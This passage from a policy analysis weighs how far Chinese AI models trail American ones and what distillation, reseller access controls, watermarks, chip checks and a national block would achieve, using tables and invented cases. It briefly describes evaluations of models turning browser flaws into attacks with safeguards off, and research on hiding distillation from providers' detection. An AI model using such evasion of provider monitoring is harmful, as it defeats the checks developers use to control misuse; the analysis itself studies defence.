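| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |

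A gap measured in months can shrink while the difference in ability grows. On Epoch AI's index, the frontier rose from 130 in June 2024 to 150 in August 2025, or about 1.5 points a month. The four-month gap of 2026 equals 8 points, which would have taken more than five months at that pace. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guesses that Moonshot's model was about six months behind when it came out in July 2026, and adds that "the months are denser now".

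The size of the gap also depends heavily on the test. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On a programming test that CAISI has not published, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Developers may have trained on the public problems, deliberately or not. The gap looks smaller still in rankings based on which answers people prefer. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%.

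Kimi K3's abilities were especially uneven. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, it beat Claude Fable 5 in a ranking of website code but solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in a mathematics test. It was further behind in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The best American models, with their safeguards switched off, gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

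The gap between US and Chinese models has narrowed unevenly. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's chart put it at 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and 9 in November 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then came within 5 points of Fable 5. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* was a typical headline in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, Fedasiuk argued that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month gap.

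The gap has since widened again. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that on 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 on another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The gap in January was 4 points. Part of the change comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to unpublished questions and long tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as new American models were released. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the lag at up to nine months.

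Four to nine months is therefore a reasonable assumption for a restriction that starts now. UK AISI warns that its estimate for hacking does not predict how soon open-weight models will match the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### How much distillation explains

Cutting off Chinese laboratories' access to answers from American models would lengthen the gap if the laboratories stay close mainly by copying those answers, but would do little if they stay close through their own work.

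The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, according to SecureWorld. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the American defence think tank CNAS, presents it as a way around a growing shortage of computing power. The shortage is real, and *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Since such companies remain only months behind Anthropic, something other than computing power must be helping them.

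Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that answers from a leading model give a new reasoning model an excellent start, but denies that they are the main driver of Chinese progress or that losing them would slow it much. Nathan Lambert, who writes the Interconnects newsletter, objects to the term "distillation attack" because it mixes a standard training method with fraud, according to bayesiansapien (2026), whose *The Distillation Panic* summarises Lambert's essay of the same name. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert adds that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to serve as teachers. A laboratory that loses access to Claude could learn from GLM-5.2 instead, so cutting off access would achieve less now than in 2024.

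The agencies give no figure for how much the copied answers improved any model. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the accused companies, strongly backed the investigation. The sceptics know how training works but have not seen the Chinese laboratories' records either. SCSP, which is worried about distillation, concedes that test scores alone cannot show whether an ability was copied or developed independently.

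Some indirect evidence supports the sceptics. R1-Zero improved at mathematics through practice. K3 came out too soon after Fable 5 to have gained most of its ability from that model, though older American models could have contributed.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at hacking. Fable 5 blocks many hacking requests, so anyone collecting its answers to train K3 would have had few about hacking. But K3 would show much the same weakness if Moonshot had focused on other skills.

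The widening gap this autumn is no better a test, because it followed both a crackdown on distillation and a run of American releases. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. Home-grown progress would continue, while progress borrowed from American models would slow with them. They single out distillation among the borrowed sources because it plausibly matters and is easier to fix than most. Nobody has measured how many months it saves. The second case below tries one, three and six.

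### The measures side by side

The table below uses the evidence in earlier sections, and figures marked "example" come from invented cases. No measure in the table stops a permitted user from sending an AI's answer to someone abroad.

| Measure and leak path | Delay | Added cost | Share of the flow stopped | Traceability | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location, payment and ownership checks, against direct access | Little for a laboratory, since resellers remain | A reseller's fee or a foreign subsidiary | High for casual users, low for laboratories: Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges got through | Low: resellers hide the customer | Travellers and foreign-owned firms lose service |
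| Identity checks, against accounts in bulk | Some: recruiting helpers takes time | 3 cents an exchange (example) | Unknown: verified users can share accounts | Names the account holder only | Passport scans and some wrongful bans |
| Approved list, against access and resale | Until general release or a substitute | High: needs a way into a listed organisation | Apparently nearly all: Anthropic saw no copying attempts on Mythos 5 | Good: the provider knows each customer | High: everyone else waits |
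| Linking accounts, against resellers | Short: Alibaba switched to a second pool | A new set of accounts | 89% of bad accounts (example) | Good: often leads to a named laboratory | 1,000 innocent accounts flagged (example) |
| Volume caps, against bulk collection | About a day for 10,000 answers from 100 accounts | More accounts | Low for small, well-chosen sets | None | Heavy users run out |
| Summarised reasoning, against distillation | Small: reconstruction recovers part of the benefit | Computing power for reconstruction | Full traces, but not answers | None | Programmers cannot see why an agent acted |
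| Altered answers, against distillation | Uncertain: practice repaired one student model but not another | Quality checks and wasted training | None | None without an added mark | Worse answers for wrongly suspected customers |
| Watermarks and audits, against republished text and student models | None | Rewording the text | None | 79% of student models in the best test, much less after rewording | Very small: most readers notice nothing |
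| Chip location checks, against smuggling | Unknown: no general requirement yet | A private fibre line, from $7,800 a month | Unknown | Finds working chips, not stored ones | Honest owners with slow connections fail |
| Remote-access licences, against rented chips | Unknown: the rule dates from November | Intermediaries and split rentals | Unknown | Depends on data centres' checks | Paperwork for data centres |
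| National block, against all foreign access to a closed model | Until a substitute appears; 19 days in June 2026 | The cost of switching models | All new answers from the provider, but no earlier ones | None | Highest: Americans lost the models too |

### A hacking skill held back for six months

In the first invented case, a closed model can write complete attacks on flaws in widely used software. Its developer wants to give defenders six months to repair 1,200 of these flaws. A sensible combination is an approved list for the full model, a public version that refuses hacking requests, and investigators who look for resold access. The 300 organisations on the list together repair 50 flaws a week, so they need 24 weeks.

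Under the alternative, a national block that works exactly as intended, any American may use the full model and no foreigner may. Foreigners, including those who work for American companies, would have done two-fifths of the repairs, so the rate falls to 30 a week without them.

The most important assumption is when an equally skilled open-weight model appears. The first and last rows use the ends of UK AISI's range.

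| Equal open-weight model appears after | Flaws left with the approved list | Flaws left with the block |
|---|---|---|
| 17 weeks (4 months) | 350 | 690 |
| 26 weeks (6 months) | 0 | 420 |
| 30 weeks (7 months) | 0 | 300 |

Both restrictions delay foreign attackers by the same four to seven months, but the list lets more defenders work during that time. The list also excludes American criminals, who would have access under the block. If the substitute arrives early, defenders can limit the harm by fixing the worst flaws first.

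Vetting the organisations at 20 hours each and $100 an hour would cost $600,000, and the developer would also give up sales of the full model. A government could license foreign repairers under a block, as the Commerce Department did on 26 June, but it would then be running its own approved list.

A long list of organisations carries more risk than a short one. If each of 300 organisations has a 0.1% chance per month of letting an attacker in, the chance of at least one break-in over six months is 1 − 0.999<sup>1,800</sup>, or 83%. With 50 organisations it is 26%, but fewer organisations would probably repair fewer flaws. If a break-in does happen, the developer can reverse it by closing the account.

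### The lead of a general model

The second company sells a general model worldwide and wants to stay ahead of a foreign laboratory that trains on its answers. It combines ownership rules, summarised reasoning and bans on linked accounts. These measures cost $50 million a year in staff and lost customers, and stop 60% of the answers from reaching the laboratory.

The calculation assumes that the partial measures remove only a fifth of the time distillation saves, because the laboratory sends its best questions first and so loses much less than 60% of the benefit. A national block removes only two-thirds of the time saved, because the laboratory keeps its old answers and can learn from open-weight teachers. The block costs the company $2 billion a year in foreign sales.

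| Time distillation saves the laboratory | Lead regained with partial measures | Lead regained with a block | Cost per month of lead, partial measures | Cost of each further month from a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.2 months | 0.7 months | $250 million | $4.2 billion |
| 3 months | 0.6 months | 2 months | $83 million | $1.4 billion |
| 6 months | 1.2 months | 4 months | $42 million | $0.7 billion |

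The last column divides the block's extra cost by the extra lead it gains. In the middle row, that is $1.95 billion for 1.4 months, or about $1.4 billion a month. The partial measures cost far less per month of lead, but they regain only 18 days, which may be too little to justify the effort. A government that valued a month's lead at more than $1.4 billion might prefer the block.

Such a government should also consider where the $2 billion goes. Some foreign customers would move to Chinese developers, who could spend the money on training. The table leaves out this effect, which could cancel much of the gain.

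If distillation saves the laboratory only a month, restrictions on answers are a poor way to protect a lead. Chip controls limit the laboratory's own training, so they belong in the combination of measures whichever side is right about distillation, and a block on answers does not replace them.

### A named military supplier

The third provider wants to refuse one foreign company that supplies an army. The company sends 10,000 requests a month, 2,000 from its own accounts and 8,000 through resellers. Ownership and identity checks stop the first 2,000. The provider takes ten days to find each reseller's pool of accounts, and the company then needs five days to arrange another pool. The company therefore has access through resellers for ten days in every fifteen, and about 5,333 of its requests succeed each month.

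The result depends on those two waiting times. Sharing indicators with other companies could shorten the search, and identity checks could make accounts slower to replace.

| Days to find a pool | Days to replace it | Requests answered | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5,333 | 47% |
| 10 | 20 | 2,667 | 73% |
| 3 | 5 | 3,000 | 70% |
| 3 | 20 | 1,043 | 90% |

Checking 2,000 suspicious accounts a month at five minutes each would take their owners 167 hours, and three investigators might cost $45,000.

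With a national block, resellers would need Americans to open accounts for them. If that took 40 days and the provider still needed ten days to find each pool, the provider would refuse 84% of the requests. That is more than under the basic combination of partial measures but less than under the best one. The provider would also have to establish everyone's nationality, which would take 8.3 million hours for 100 million accounts at five minutes each.

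Neither approach would delay the supplier much, because the supplier can download a model. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites Chinese military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and Russian developers who adapt Qwen and DeepSeek for use on offline computers in Ukraine. The supplier could also train a downloaded model on answers from American models, as Chinese military researchers have done.

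Tracing may also get harder. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes researchers at a Chinese university who tried to hide distillation from the teacher model's provider and to make it hard to detect in the student model. A provider that wants to weaken the army, not just avoid serving it, should expect to achieve very little.

### The case for a block

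A national block is fast. In June 2026, Anthropic took both models offline less than five hours after the letter arrived, while the new classifier that let Fable 5 return took more than two weeks. If a jailbreak could spread within a day, only the block would be quick enough.

A national block is also a clear rule, because officials don't have to define a suspicious pattern of use or decide how many false positives to accept, and a company can't argue that a particular foreign customer is harmless.

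The argument is most persuasive for a skill that nobody can get elsewhere. In the July tests of K3, for example, the best American models, without their safeguards, could take full control through browser flaws that K3 could not fully exploit even once. While that gap lasted, a block on those versions would have withheld a skill that foreigners could not get by downloading a model. If one serious attack could do permanent damage, even a delay of a few months might justify a heavy burden on customers.

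But Chinese models can have a skill even when American models are better at it. *Red Lines*, a study of seven Chinese developers, argues for judging risk by what their systems can do, not only by how far behind they are. K3 finished the 32-step simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models finished it in six or seven. K3's success rate may be enough for an attacker who wants to break into a small, badly defended company. A national block would make more sense for browser attacks than for this kind of attack.

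The June order took effect quickly because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. Speed is therefore a better argument for a power to suspend a dangerous model for all users, including Americans, than for a national block.

### The case against any restriction

Opponents of restriction can point to substitutes. In *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, Hsiao (2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models, so even customers with full access to Claude sometimes choose other models. In *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, Thompson (2026) thinks the leading American laboratories will be fine anyway and that the United States should make room for open models of its own. That would give foreign users an American alternative to Qwen or Kimi.

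Restrictions also harm allies and customers. British hospitals had done nothing wrong when they lost Fable 5, and they now know it can happen again. Restrictions can also affect American companies. Lambert warned in May that alarm over distillation was contributing to bills and congressional oversight aimed at US firms that build on Chinese models.

A sudden cut-off also gives companies a reason to build a rival model, which few would pay to train while they could buy a good one cheaply. In a commentary, Fudan University interprets the American campaign against distillation as unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Chinese developers who agree have good reason to rely on American services as little as possible.

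The incentive argument is weaker for China than for other countries. According to CNAS, the Chinese leadership already treats AI as central to its competition with the United States, so it would fund domestic models whatever Anthropic did. A government in Europe or Brazil that had been content to buy American models is more likely to change its plans.

Substitutes have also become less attractive since July. Huxiu reports that Zhipu's newer GLM-5.4 scores 42 on the Artificial Analysis index at $5.08 a task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01. A foreign hospital that switched from Sol to GLM-5.4 today would pay five times as much for a weaker model. It might still switch for patient records or emergency work, where a sudden shutdown would be worse than paying the higher price.
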